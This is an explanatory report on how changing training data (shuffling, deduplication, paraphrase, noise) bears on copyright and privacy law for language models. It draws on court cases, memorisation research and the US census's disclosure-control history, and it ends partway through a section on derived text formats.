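# Changing training data to meet copyright and privacy law, and what language models still learn from it

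## What the law restricts and what changing the data can alter

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of texts that runs to trillions of words for the largest models. Authors and publishers hold copyright in much of this text. Much of it also describes real people, and data protection law limits what a developer may do with their details. A developer who may not use a text as it stands can seek permission or change the corpus: shuffle the text, remove duplicates, leave some works out, paraphrase, strip out names, add calibrated noise, or substitute text that another model wrote. A transformation is any such change that a developer makes to meet a legal limit. It may reduce the data's utility, meaning how well the data still serve their purpose, which here is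 what the trained model can do.

Whether transforming the data solves a legal problem depends on the stage at which the problem arises. Suppose a magazine publishes a profile of a beekeeper that gives her name, village and telephone number. A developer downloads the profile and stores it with millions of other pages in a corpus. During training, computers copy the profile again, in pieces, as the model processes it. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that may or may not contain anything recognisable from the profile. The model then generates text, called outputs, for its users.

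A separate legal question arises at each of these four stages. If the developer rewrites the profile in new words before training, the model doesn't learn the magazine's phrasing, but it may still learn the telephone number. If the developer instead deletes the name and number, the beekeeper's privacy is better protected, but the magazine has the same copyright complaint.

### How a model learns a text and how it can retain one

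Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the corpus, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which developers repeat this step across a whole corpus of broad text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from the pretrained weights and uses a smaller collection, such as a hospital's notes.

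Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all earlier tokens) ).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive correct tokens, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens.

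This training procedure does not separate learning how English works from learning the text of a particular article, since both lower the perplexity. Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text or facts, as opposed to general patterns. Extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorised. The legal scholar Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper treat extraction as the observable consequence of memorisation. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), they also stress that generation is often a matter of chance. A model commonly draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will therefore reproduce a fifty-token passage in full about 60 per cent of the time. At 0.9 it will do so about once in two hundred attempts, and at 0.5 practically never.

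Researchers can also look for memorisation that nobody has yet extracted. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training corpus. The simplest version checks whether the model's perplexity on the text is unusually low compared with its perplexity on similar texts it never saw. Researchers can also plant a canary, an invented record, in the training data to measure how much a model leaks. For example, they might add the line "The code for Ana's locker is 583107". General knowledge of English doesn't help predict that number, so if the trained model gives the line a lower perplexity with 583107 than with nearly any of the other 999,999 possible codes, it has memorised the line. If it completes "The code for Ana's locker is" with those six digits, the researchers have extracted the code.

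### Copies in the corpus and during training

A 2001 EU directive gives authors a very wide right to control reproduction in any form, temporary or permanent, whole or partial. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Infopaq* (2009) that copying even eleven words can count as reproduction if they express the author's own creation. Storing the beekeeper's profile on a server is a reproduction. Whether training makes further reproductions is disputed. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, argue that training is not reproduction, while *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may be.

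Most of the argument, though, concerns an exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The person copying must have lawful access to the work, and if the rightholder opts out, the developer needs a licence. Rightholders opt out for online material by machine-readable means. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives metadata and website terms as examples, and robots.txt, a file of instructions to web crawlers, is another. Article 3 has a parallel exception for scientific research organisations, with no opt-out.

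Legislators wrote the text and data mining exception in 2019, before today's chatbots, and scholars disagree about how much of AI development it covers. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright academics, accepted that the exception can cover some training operations but not every stage of a model's life. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the exceptions permit only extraction and reproduction for mining, not later acts that copyright restricts.

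*Like Company v Google* gives the Court of Justice its first chance to settle the matter. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini, relying on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, proposed that the judges decline to answer those two, because nothing showed that Like Company's articles were in Gemini's training data and because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

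The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports Advocate General Szpunar's view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers must not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar found no reason to narrow the exception further under copyright law's "three-step test", which requires an exception to be confined to special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and not unreasonably harm the rightholder.

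This is the most authoritative statement so far that Europe allows such training, but it is weaker than the headlines suggested. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warned that on the hypothetical questions he would sometimes give only a provisional view, which he might refine in later cases. The opinion's economic premises are also open to challenge. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, 34 points of the opinion rest on premises about the market, and 18 of those cite no source. The premises include that a market for training licences already exists, that free training would reduce licensing revenue and that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs. Schrepel does not call these wrong. But the first two are in some tension with a finding of no unreasonable harm, and numbers would help in assessing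 them.

The opinion does not bind the judges. They were still deliberating in late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks the case.

American law has no exception for text and data mining and no statutory opt-out. Developers rely on fair use, a defence under which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work. Two federal judges in California applied it to language models in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The judge held that copying books to train a model and scanning print books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He rejected the defence for pirated copies that the company had kept in a central library. A Mondaq article concludes that unlawfully acquired training data can undermine a system even if its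 output is defensible.

The developer also won *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later. The judge treated market harm as the most important factor and found that the authors had brought too little evidence of it. He thought unlicensed training would often be unlawful if claimants brought better evidence, because a model can flood the market with competing books. The fair use defence failed in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had trained a rival to the claimant's legal research service.

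Changing the data solves only some of the legal problems with copying works for training. Leaving out a work whose owner has objected meets the European condition. Paraphrasing it may not, because somebody has to copy the work first, and that copy needs its own legal basis. Shuffling the sentences of a pirated book does not undo the piracy. And if the harm in *Kadrey* is that models produce many competing books, a model that has memorised nothing could still cause it.

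### The weights

Wolters Kluwer's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law* observes that the directive's mining exception appears to rest on the assumption that copies arise during data preparation and that none remain in the model. Memorisation contradicts that assumption, and two courts had to address memorisation within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce them, exactly or with small changes, in answer to simple requests such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". OpenAI replied that its models store no texts and only reflect patterns from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics with the outputs, ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex, and concluded that the weights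 contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It held that this counted as a copy regardless of how the storage works technically, even though the model holds the text only as probabilities. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in the model and in outputs, to disclose its related revenue and to pay damages.

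The court also held that the mining exception did not protect these copies, but commentators disagree about what this means for training. Meese reads the exception as covering the compilation of the corpus, including the conversion of web pages into machine-readable text, but not training. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the ruling as allowing training as long as it does not lead to memorisation. The passages that Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes from the judgment support Open Future's reading. In them the court accepts that a developer may turn information about syntax, word choice and repetition into model parameters, but objects that these lyrics went into the parameters whole. If that reading is right, transforming the data in a way that prevents memorisation keeps the developer within the exception. Conventus Law notes that GEMA's memorisation claim left out the preparatory copying,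 which had taken place in the United States, so the corpus itself was hardly at issue.

A week earlier the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. One question was whether the model was itself an "infringing copy" under the British rules on importing and dealing in such copies. The judge held that it was not, because an object can be an infringing copy only if it has at some time contained a copy, and in her view these weights never had. She relied on expert evidence that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one.

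Given that ratio, the model cannot hold all of its training images, but it could still hold some. The judge accepted that memorisation can happen, for instance with watermarks that recur very often in the data, but Getty had not shown that the model held any of its own works. Taylor Wessing's lawyers conclude that the two courts reasoned in comparable ways and differed over what had been proved. This is mostly persuasive, though the London judge also said in general terms that the model stores none of the works at the end of training. A Munich court would be unlikely to say that without first looking at outputs.

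Either ruling could still change on appeal. The Munich judgment was not final when Meese described it, and she thought OpenAI would very likely appeal. In the London case, Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to take the "infringing copy" point to the Court of Appeal. Lemley and Cooper, who cite sources from as late as the end of August 2026, still credit the two trial decisions with drawing attention to the question, and add that no American court has yet faced it. American judges have rejected only the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

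Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will settle on a functional test, under which a model holds a copy of a work only if getting the model to output that work is straightforward. The test applies to each work separately, so one model could contain a copy of a famous song but not of the beekeeper's profile. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely reading of current law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but the test does not always favor developers, since OpenAI would have lost under it on the facts of the Munich case.

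The weak point of the functional test is the word "straightforward". A passage that appears in six attempts out of ten surely qualifies, but one that appears once in two hundred attempts, and only when the user supplies the preceding paragraph, may or may not. Still, transforming the data can influence this question more directly than any other legal question about training. A developer who removes the duplicates of a song, or paraphrases it, lowers the probability of extraction, which is what a court would examine under a functional test.

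### The outputs

An output infringes if it reproduces protected expression, whatever the legal status of the model's weights. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its model output because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the model, and users' requests had been simple. The court left open whether OpenAI would also be responsible if a user provoked the reproduction.

Developers can limit what a model outputs without changing the corpus, by training the finished model to refuse or by filtering its output. This helped in *Kadrey*, where Meta had trained its models further so that they would not output memorised text. The claimants' expert, using prompts designed to extract that text, never got more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the claimants' books. However, such measures do not remove memorised text from the weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning,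 that text could still count as a copy even if the model does not output it, although a claimant would find this much harder to prove.

An output can also infringe copyright even when the training data are lawful. Gemini answers questions about the news partly by fetching web pages when the question is asked and composing a reply from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The text comes straight from the publisher's site, so changing the training data cannot affect it. Anyone may repeat an article's facts, but Szpunar would find a possible infringement if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if the reply reused the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original.

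The example Like Company itself gave probably fails this test. Its article was about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary described a special pool, including its dimensions, and the worries of local critics, none of which was in the article.

### Personal data

Data protection law, unlike copyright, largely concerns facts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, however it is worded. Collecting the beekeeper's profile, training on it and printing her telephone number in an answer each count as processing her data, and each needs a legal basis. Whether the model's weights count as personal data is again harder to settle. If they do, she may have rights against whoever holds the model, such as access or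 erasure. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a more cautious line in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training corpus from it, directly or by probabilistic means, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Assessors have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

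The board wants documentary proof covering the choice of sources, the filtering and minimisation of data before training, privacy-protecting training methods, limits on outputs, and tests of how the model withstands attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. Many of these measures are transformations. If the developer's proof is accepted, the GDPR no longer applies to operating the model, even if the original training broke the law, though the authorities can still punish the unlawful training.

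This standard is stricter than the functional test for copyright and covers different things. One telephone number in an otherwise garbled answer would not copy the profile, but it could disclose personal data. Proving that a text was in the training data also has different consequences. For a novel, it provides evidence for a lawsuit, of the kind Like Company lacked, while for a patient's letter in an HIV clinic's fine-tuning data, it reveals the diagnosis by itself.

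Two later developments bear on the board's test. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them; it depends on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Both suggest that a model's status may depend on who holds it and what else that holder knows. This might benefit a company that offers its model only through a filtered service. A company that publishes its weights would probably benefit less, since it cannot control who downloads them or what other records they have.

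## How statistical offices trade accuracy for confidentiality: the US census

Statistical offices were asking how much a publication reveals about the people it describes long before anyone asked this about language models. The US Census Bureau counts every resident once a decade and publishes billions of statistics from the answers, many of them for single city blocks. Since 1929 the law has forbidden its staff to release data that could identify an individual, though it doesn't define "identify". For the 2020 census the Bureau replaced its old protection method with a mathematically stricter one. The change started a long dispute about how large the risk had been and how much accuracy to give up to reduce it.

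### The methods and what each one damages

Statistical disclosure control means altering data so that an office can publish them without revealing confidential facts about individuals. The LMU Open Science Center's *Statistical disclosure control* distinguishes two kinds of harm. Re-identification means singling out a person in the released data. Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a person without needing to find their record, as when a table shows that everyone living on a street is on welfare.

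Suppose a statistical office records the village, age, occupation and income of every resident of a county. The beekeeper from the magazine profile is the only one in her village, so a table of total income by village and occupation would reveal her income.

The office could leave that cell blank, which is called suppression. The numbers it still publishes are exact, but the blanks fall on small villages and rare occupations, so an average of the remaining cells leaves out the county's unusual people. One blank is also rarely enough, because if the table gives the village's total, a reader can subtract the other occupations to recover the missing figure. The office then has to blank more cells that were harmless on their own.

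Recoding replaces detailed categories with broader ones, so "beekeeper" becomes "agriculture" and 43 becomes "40 to 49". Totals for the broad categories stay correct, but differences within each category disappear. Capping the highest incomes, a related method, leaves the median unchanged but lowers the mean and hides inequality among the top earners.

The Bureau relied on swapping for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. It paired households in different areas that shared key characteristics and exchanged their locations in the data, concentrating on households that stood out. This kept the number of people in each area the same and, because whole households moved, preserved the relationships between their members. But swapping weakens the link between people and places. If the beekeeper's household trades places with one in another village, the data will show the wrong number of beekeepers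 in both villages, and a study of how income varies with distance from the nearest town will find a weaker relationship than the real one. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, so researchers couldn't correct for this.

Adding noise means adding a random number to each value or count. If the noise averages zero, the mean of many values barely changes, but single values become unreliable, the spread grows and correlations weaken. With this method, the office can publish how it generated the noise, so statisticians can account for some of the distortion.

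In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that statistical offices publish synthetic records instead of real ones. An office would fit a statistical model to the confidential data, use it to generate invented people, and release several such sets so that researchers could see how much their results varied between them. Synthetic records preserve only the relationships that the model includes. If beekeepers earn less after a wet summer but the model omits this, the synthetic records won't show it, and researchers can't tell from those records that it is missing. Language model developers now do something similar with text.

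### Comparing risk and utility

In 2001 George Duncan and colleagues proposed a chart called the risk-utility map for choosing between such methods. One axis shows disclosure risk, the other shows utility, and each possible release is a point. Publishing the original data gives the highest risk and utility, while publishing nothing reduces both to zero. As the office adds more noise or swaps more households, the point moves along a curve from the original data towards zero. The office decides how much risk it will tolerate, then picks the most useful release within that limit.

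The result depends heavily on how the office measures utility. Specific utility is whether a particular analysis gives nearly the same answer on the changed data as on the original. General utility is how closely the changed data as a whole resemble the original. One way to test general utility is to train a classifier to tell original records from changed ones. The data pass if the classifier does no better than guessing.

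Data can pass either test and fail the other. If the office rounds every income to the nearest thousand dollars, a classifier can easily detect the changed records, since real incomes seldom end in three zeros, yet the average income remains almost exactly right. If the office instead takes a file of a million households and replaces the forty in one remote valley with forty from elsewhere, the classifier detects almost none of the changes, but a study of the valley is worthless because the data describe households that don't live there.

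### The reconstruction experiment

For the 2010 census, the Bureau treated tables as safer than individual records. It released individual records only as a 10 per cent sample, and only for areas of at least 100,000 people, but it released tables for every block, protected only by swapping and aggregation. Between 2016 and 2018, its staff tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the tables.

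Reconstructing records from the published tables takes no computing in the smallest blocks. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with a single resident. One table gives his race, another gives his sex and age group, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together they make up his record. In larger blocks, each table supplies equations that the records must satisfy, and software searches for a set of records that satisfies them all.

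The staff then added names by matching the reconstructed records by block, sex and age to commercial databases of names and addresses, and checked the results against the confidential census answers. In the first results, 46.48 per cent of reconstructed records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an independent review, the Bureau estimated that an attacker could determine the race or ethnicity of 17 per cent of the population with high certainty. When the staff replaced the commercial data with the census's own file, to imitate a better-informed attacker, the figure rose to 58 per cent.

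The Bureau announced its new method in September 2017, years before it published a full account of the experiment. In the meantime, critics worked from slides and court papers.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn from the national distribution of age and sex, then drew further combinations of age and sex at random. Someone in the block matched 52.6 per cent of these combinations. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8 per cent of the time. Together, these two methods would match 40.9 per cent of records by chance, not far below the Bureau's 46.48 per cent.

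Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, also argued that the reconstruction revealed little beyond what block statistics are meant to reveal. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, added that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records.

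Defending the Bureau, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) replied in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that the simulation estimates the chance of finding somebody of a given age and sex in a random block, which isn't the same as reconstructing the people who live there. That is a fair technical point, but the critics were also right to ask for a baseline. When Abowd and colleagues included one, the results supported the critics for the population as a whole. With the commercial data, the attack got race and ethnicity right in 41.2 per cent of attempts, while guessing the most common combination in each block was right in 45.9 per cent.

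Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people for whom such guesses fail. They count it as a breach only when an attacker infers something about a person that the statistics wouldn't have revealed without that person's own answers. If 96.7 per cent of a county is white, guessing that a resident is white reveals nothing from her census form. So they selected people who were alone in their sex and age group in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. They also kept only blocks where the tables allow exactly one reconstruction, which was their answer to Muralidhar. Once ages are grouped, 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, meet this condition.

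About 3.4 million people met all these conditions. With attacker data as good as the census's own, the attack produced guesses for 2.4 million of them, and 95 per cent were correct. Guessing the most common combination was correct for 2.5 per cent, and guessing each combination in proportion to its share of the block was correct for about 20 per cent.

The critics were not persuaded. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) show that for over 90 per cent of the population, reconstruction takes only a few published tables and some subtraction. This is in tension with the earlier claim about infinite reconstructions, though that claim concerned a version with exact ages. They infer that the Bureau probably knew in 2010 how easy reconstruction was and thought the risk very small. They also call the confirmation step circular. If ten women in a block share an age group, a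 race and an ethnicity, the procedure assigns their names at random and then counts all ten as confirmed.

The circularity objection seriously weakens the headline figures, but it has much less effect on the result for the 3.4 million people who were each the only person of their sex and age group in their block. The case for abandoning swapping therefore rests on about 1 per cent of the population, but these are the people swapping was supposed to protect.

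How much harm they faced is a separate question. With the commercial data the Bureau actually had, the attack was just as accurate but attempted to re-identify fewer than 600,000 of them. The National Academies knew of no case in which anyone outside the Bureau had re-identified a person from swapped tables. Ruggles and Van Riper add that an intruder could often learn a person's race and age more easily elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues answer that a similar attack might expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not test this.

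### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes the comparison with and without one person's data into a definition. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let M be a procedure that uses chance to turn a dataset into something publishable. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

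Differential privacy requires a published result to be nearly as likely without any one person's data as with it. The number epsilon (ε) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. At an epsilon of 1, they can differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Someone who thought a given person was equally likely to be in the data or not could be at most 73 per cent sure either way after seeing the result. The guarantee here protects each person, so the person is called the privacy unit. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, which swapping and suppression cannot offer.

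To publish a count this way, an office can add noise from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls equally on both sides. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough, because shifting the curve by 1 never changes its height by more than a factor of e^ε. The chance that the noise moves the count by more than t is e^(−εt). At ε = 1, the count moves by more than 3 about 5 per cent of the time. For a block of 7 people, that means publishing a number below 4 or above 10. For a town of 7,000, an error of 3 is a negligible 0.04 per cent. At ε = 0.1, errors above 3 occur 74 per cent of the time.

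Publishing more weakens the guarantee, because the epsilons of separate releases about the same people add up. An office could divide a total epsilon of 1 equally among a hundred tables, giving each 0.01, but every count would be off by about 100 people on average. The Bureau calls the total its privacy-loss budget.

Its main algorithm for 2020, TopDown, adds noise to the counts at each level from the nation down to the block. The noise is drawn from a bell curve rather than the Laplace distribution and meets a slightly relaxed definition of differential privacy. TopDown then adjusts the counts so that none is negative or fractional and the blocks add up to their counties and states. State populations stay exact because they determine seats in Congress, and the number of housing units in each block also stays exact. The adjustment removes much of the noise but can introduce a bias. If a true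 count of zero receives noise of −2, the adjustment raises it back to zero, but if it receives +2, it stays at 2. Empty categories therefore tend to gain people, and since the totals have to add up, categories with more people tend to lose them.

Users who saw early demonstration files complained about the errors, and the Bureau raised epsilon in response. Epsilon went from 4 to 17 for the person tables used in redistricting, the redrawing of electoral districts, and reached 53 for these and the later demographic and housing tables together. Muralidhar and Ruggles, who put the final value for individual demographic data at 39.91, point out that Dwork had in mind values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or at most about 1. They calculate e^39.91, roughly 2 followed by 17 zeros, and treat it as the odds of disclosure. This is a misreading, because the figure is an upper limit on what the worst possible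 attack could learn, not a measure of what any attack does learn, though a limit that high guarantees practically no protection.

The evidence that the 2020 method protects people comes from an experiment. Abowd and colleagues put the 2010 data through the final 2020 settings and repeated their attack. For the most vulnerable group, the attack's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 22 per cent, about what proportional guessing achieves. When half of all housing units were swapped, the attack was still right about three times in four, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 method. Suppression under the 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level redistricting tables. On Duncan's map, the 2020 method does much better than swapping or suppression for redistricting. However, all the researchers worked for the Bureau or its contractors at the time,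 and they tested the method only against their own kind of attack.

### Small places and small groups

The table, from the same experiment, gives the share of people in the original 2010 file who have a matching record in the protected file, with the same block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

| People in the block | 2010 swapping | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0% | 8.0% |
| 10–49 | 94.1% | 18.2% |
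| 100–249 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 99.3% | 77.0% |

A low share is good for confidentiality, but it makes the published residents of a small block very different from the real ones. Much of this error cancels out when users combine blocks. An analysis by Kenny and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found the adjusted 2020 data about as accurate as swapped data. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than other census errors, but they could be substantial where few people live.

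The Bureau tuned the method so that courts and mapmakers could use the redistricting data to check whether a minority group makes up the majority of a district. Its target was for the largest demographic group's share of the population, in any area of more than 500 people, to be within 5 percentage points of the collected value 95 per cent of the time.

The published data were less reliable for other uses. The algorithm processed people and housing separately, so dividing one count by the other to get household size can give impossible answers, such as less than one person per household. In the published data, some blocks have residents but only vacant homes. Muralidhar and Ruggles also list blocks with residents that lie entirely under water and blocks inhabited only by children. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house with a published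 population of 14 where five or fewer people really lived.

The Census Bureau left some data unpublished. The main demographic file had 36 tables for blocks, down from 73 in 2010, and the Bureau planned four tables for detailed ethnic groups and tribes in place of more than sixty. The main file came out in May 2023, almost two years later in the cycle than its predecessor. The pandemic had delayed the census, but the National Academies attribute the file's further delay mainly to the late decision to adopt differential privacy.

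On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, reversed course and banned noise from all its statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes "coarsening" (rounding, grouping and ranges) the preferred method and allows suppression as a last resort. It does not mention swapping. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have said that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain, and that the choice between accuracy, confidentiality and detail is a policy matter.

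They have a point about trust, as the house with 14 residents suggests, but the ban doesn't remove the trade-off. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) argues that noise often gives more accurate results than rounding, and warns that small areas will lose detail or disappear from the tables. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. By August, one of the Bureau's main annual surveys had already been delayed indefinitely. That month, officials conceded that they would have to stop publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One of them said that small groups have always been the hardest to protect and the most hurt by protection. The new order may leave these groups without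 even the unreliable numbers they got under the 2020 method.

### Questions for a changed text corpus

A developer who changes a text corpus has to say what it should still be useful for. Perplexity averaged over a large collection of ordinary text is closer to a test of general usefulness than of usefulness for a specific purpose. It may barely change even when the model can no longer answer questions about one rare drug, just as the file of a million households passed its test without the valley.

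The developer also has to say whom the change protects against. The census attack combined tables that looked harmless separately with a list of names from elsewhere. A person typing questions into a chatbot can do less than a company that has downloaded the model's weights and holds a hospital's appointment list. Deleting names from medical notes might stop the chatbot user from identifying patients but not the company. A guarantee that covers both, such as the one from noise added during training, is weak if its epsilon is large.

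In the census, the people who differed from their neighbours were the easiest to identify, and protecting them reduced the accuracy of their statistics most. The equivalents in a text corpus may be patients with rare diseases, people who write in languages with few speakers, or the only beekeeper in a village. Lower accuracy for these groups would barely change the trained model's average score, so the developer would have to test for it separately.

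## Shuffling sentences and words

Shuffling cuts a text into pieces and puts them in random order, which makes the text hard to read without deleting any of it. The effect depends on the size of the pieces. Shuffling a novel by word breaks up nearly all of its sentences, which shuffling by sentence would leave intact.

### Corpora that researchers shuffled before sharing

In January 2015, the computational linguist Djamé Seddah posted *Copyright question again* (Seddah, 2015) to Corpora-List, a mailing list for people who build text collections. He had heard that shuffling a corpus so that nobody can recover its sentence order is enough to reduce the risk of copyright infringement, and he asked whether anyone could confirm this.

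John Burger (2015) of MITRE, an American research organisation, replied that he and his colleagues had done this with several corpora. They had shared the corpora through the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, and lawyers at both organisations had approved. In the same thread, the linguist Mark Davies reported no trouble from distributing the full text of two corpora, of 450 million and 1.9 billion words, which he had altered slightly to avoid copyright problems.

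These replies describe what people did without legal consequences, which is weaker evidence of legality than a court ruling. Another message in the *Copyright question again* thread warned that scrambled web corpora might disappear if newspapers obtained copyright in single sentences. In Europe, that risk already existed after the *Infopaq* ruling on eleven-word extracts.

The best-known shuffled corpus is OSCAR, which the French research institute Inria released in 2019. Its creators took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, sorted the text by language, and then shuffled the lines. A line is the text between two line breaks, which on a web page is often a whole paragraph.

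The corpus's page gives no reason for the shuffling, but copyright is the most likely reason. Inria states that it owns none of the text and offers to remove works whose owners complain. At first, anyone who wanted an unshuffled copy had to write in and describe how they planned to use it. And Seddah, who had asked the question in 2015, later developed the French language model CamemBERT with three of OSCAR's creators.

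CamemBERT appears on OSCAR's list of models trained on the corpus, but its developers used an unshuffled copy of the French text, so it doesn't prove that shuffled lines are good enough for training. The OSCAR team later allowed Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to distribute the unshuffled corpora to everyone, so the shuffling no longer protected anyone.

The team later rebuilt the corpus around whole documents. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) write that this could suit large generative models better. Earlier versions had also identified the language of each line separately, which split up multilingual pages. The new version kept neighbouring lines together, and the team chose not to remove repeated lines from most of it, because that could ruin song lyrics or a forum discussion in which several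 people gave the same answer.

Keeping documents whole left less text for small languages. The Alemannic German corpus shrank from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes because a page that is mostly standard German now counts as German, even if some of its lines are Alemannic.

### Derived text formats

Researchers in the humanities have developed the idea behind shuffling further than anyone else. They want to publish the data behind their studies of modern novels, but European exceptions for text mining let them share copies of the novels only with a limited group of people. They can instead publish a derived text format, a version of a text from which a program has removed enough information that, ideally, copyright no longer applies, but that keeps enough for at least one kind of analysis.

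Text+'s *Derived Text Formats*, a guide from a German research consortium, lists four operations: delete, retain, replace and swap. The simplest result is a count of how often each word occurs. Another is a table of n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. In five stories by the novelist Theodor Fontane, the most frequent 3-gram is "gott sei dank" ("thank God"), which occurs 43 times. The guide also shows the opening of Fontane's *Effi Briest* in segments of 20 tokens. The tokens are in random order within each segment, but the segments stay in sequence, and every word is labelled with its dictionary form and part of speech.

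Iacino, Kamocki and colleagues (2024), in *Legal status of Derived Text Formats*, set out the legal argument under German law, which largely follows EU directives. They treat making a derived text format and publishing it as separate acts. Software that counts the words in a novel must first copy the novel, if only into a computer's memory. They argue that the exceptions for text and data mining cover this copy, even if the resulting file is only raw material for a later study.

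Publishing a file needs no copyright exception if nothing protected remains in it. Iacino and colleagues derive three conditions for this from judgments of the Court of Justice. First, no single piece may express the author's own creation. They consider this risk almost negligible for pieces shorter than eleven words, and point out that German courts have refused protection to slogans such as "Thalia verführt zum Lesen" ("Thalia tempts into reading"). Second, it must be impossible to reassemble the pieces into long original passages. Third, the author's creative contribution must not be recognisable. This last condition comes from a 2019 case about a two-second music sample and may not apply to text.

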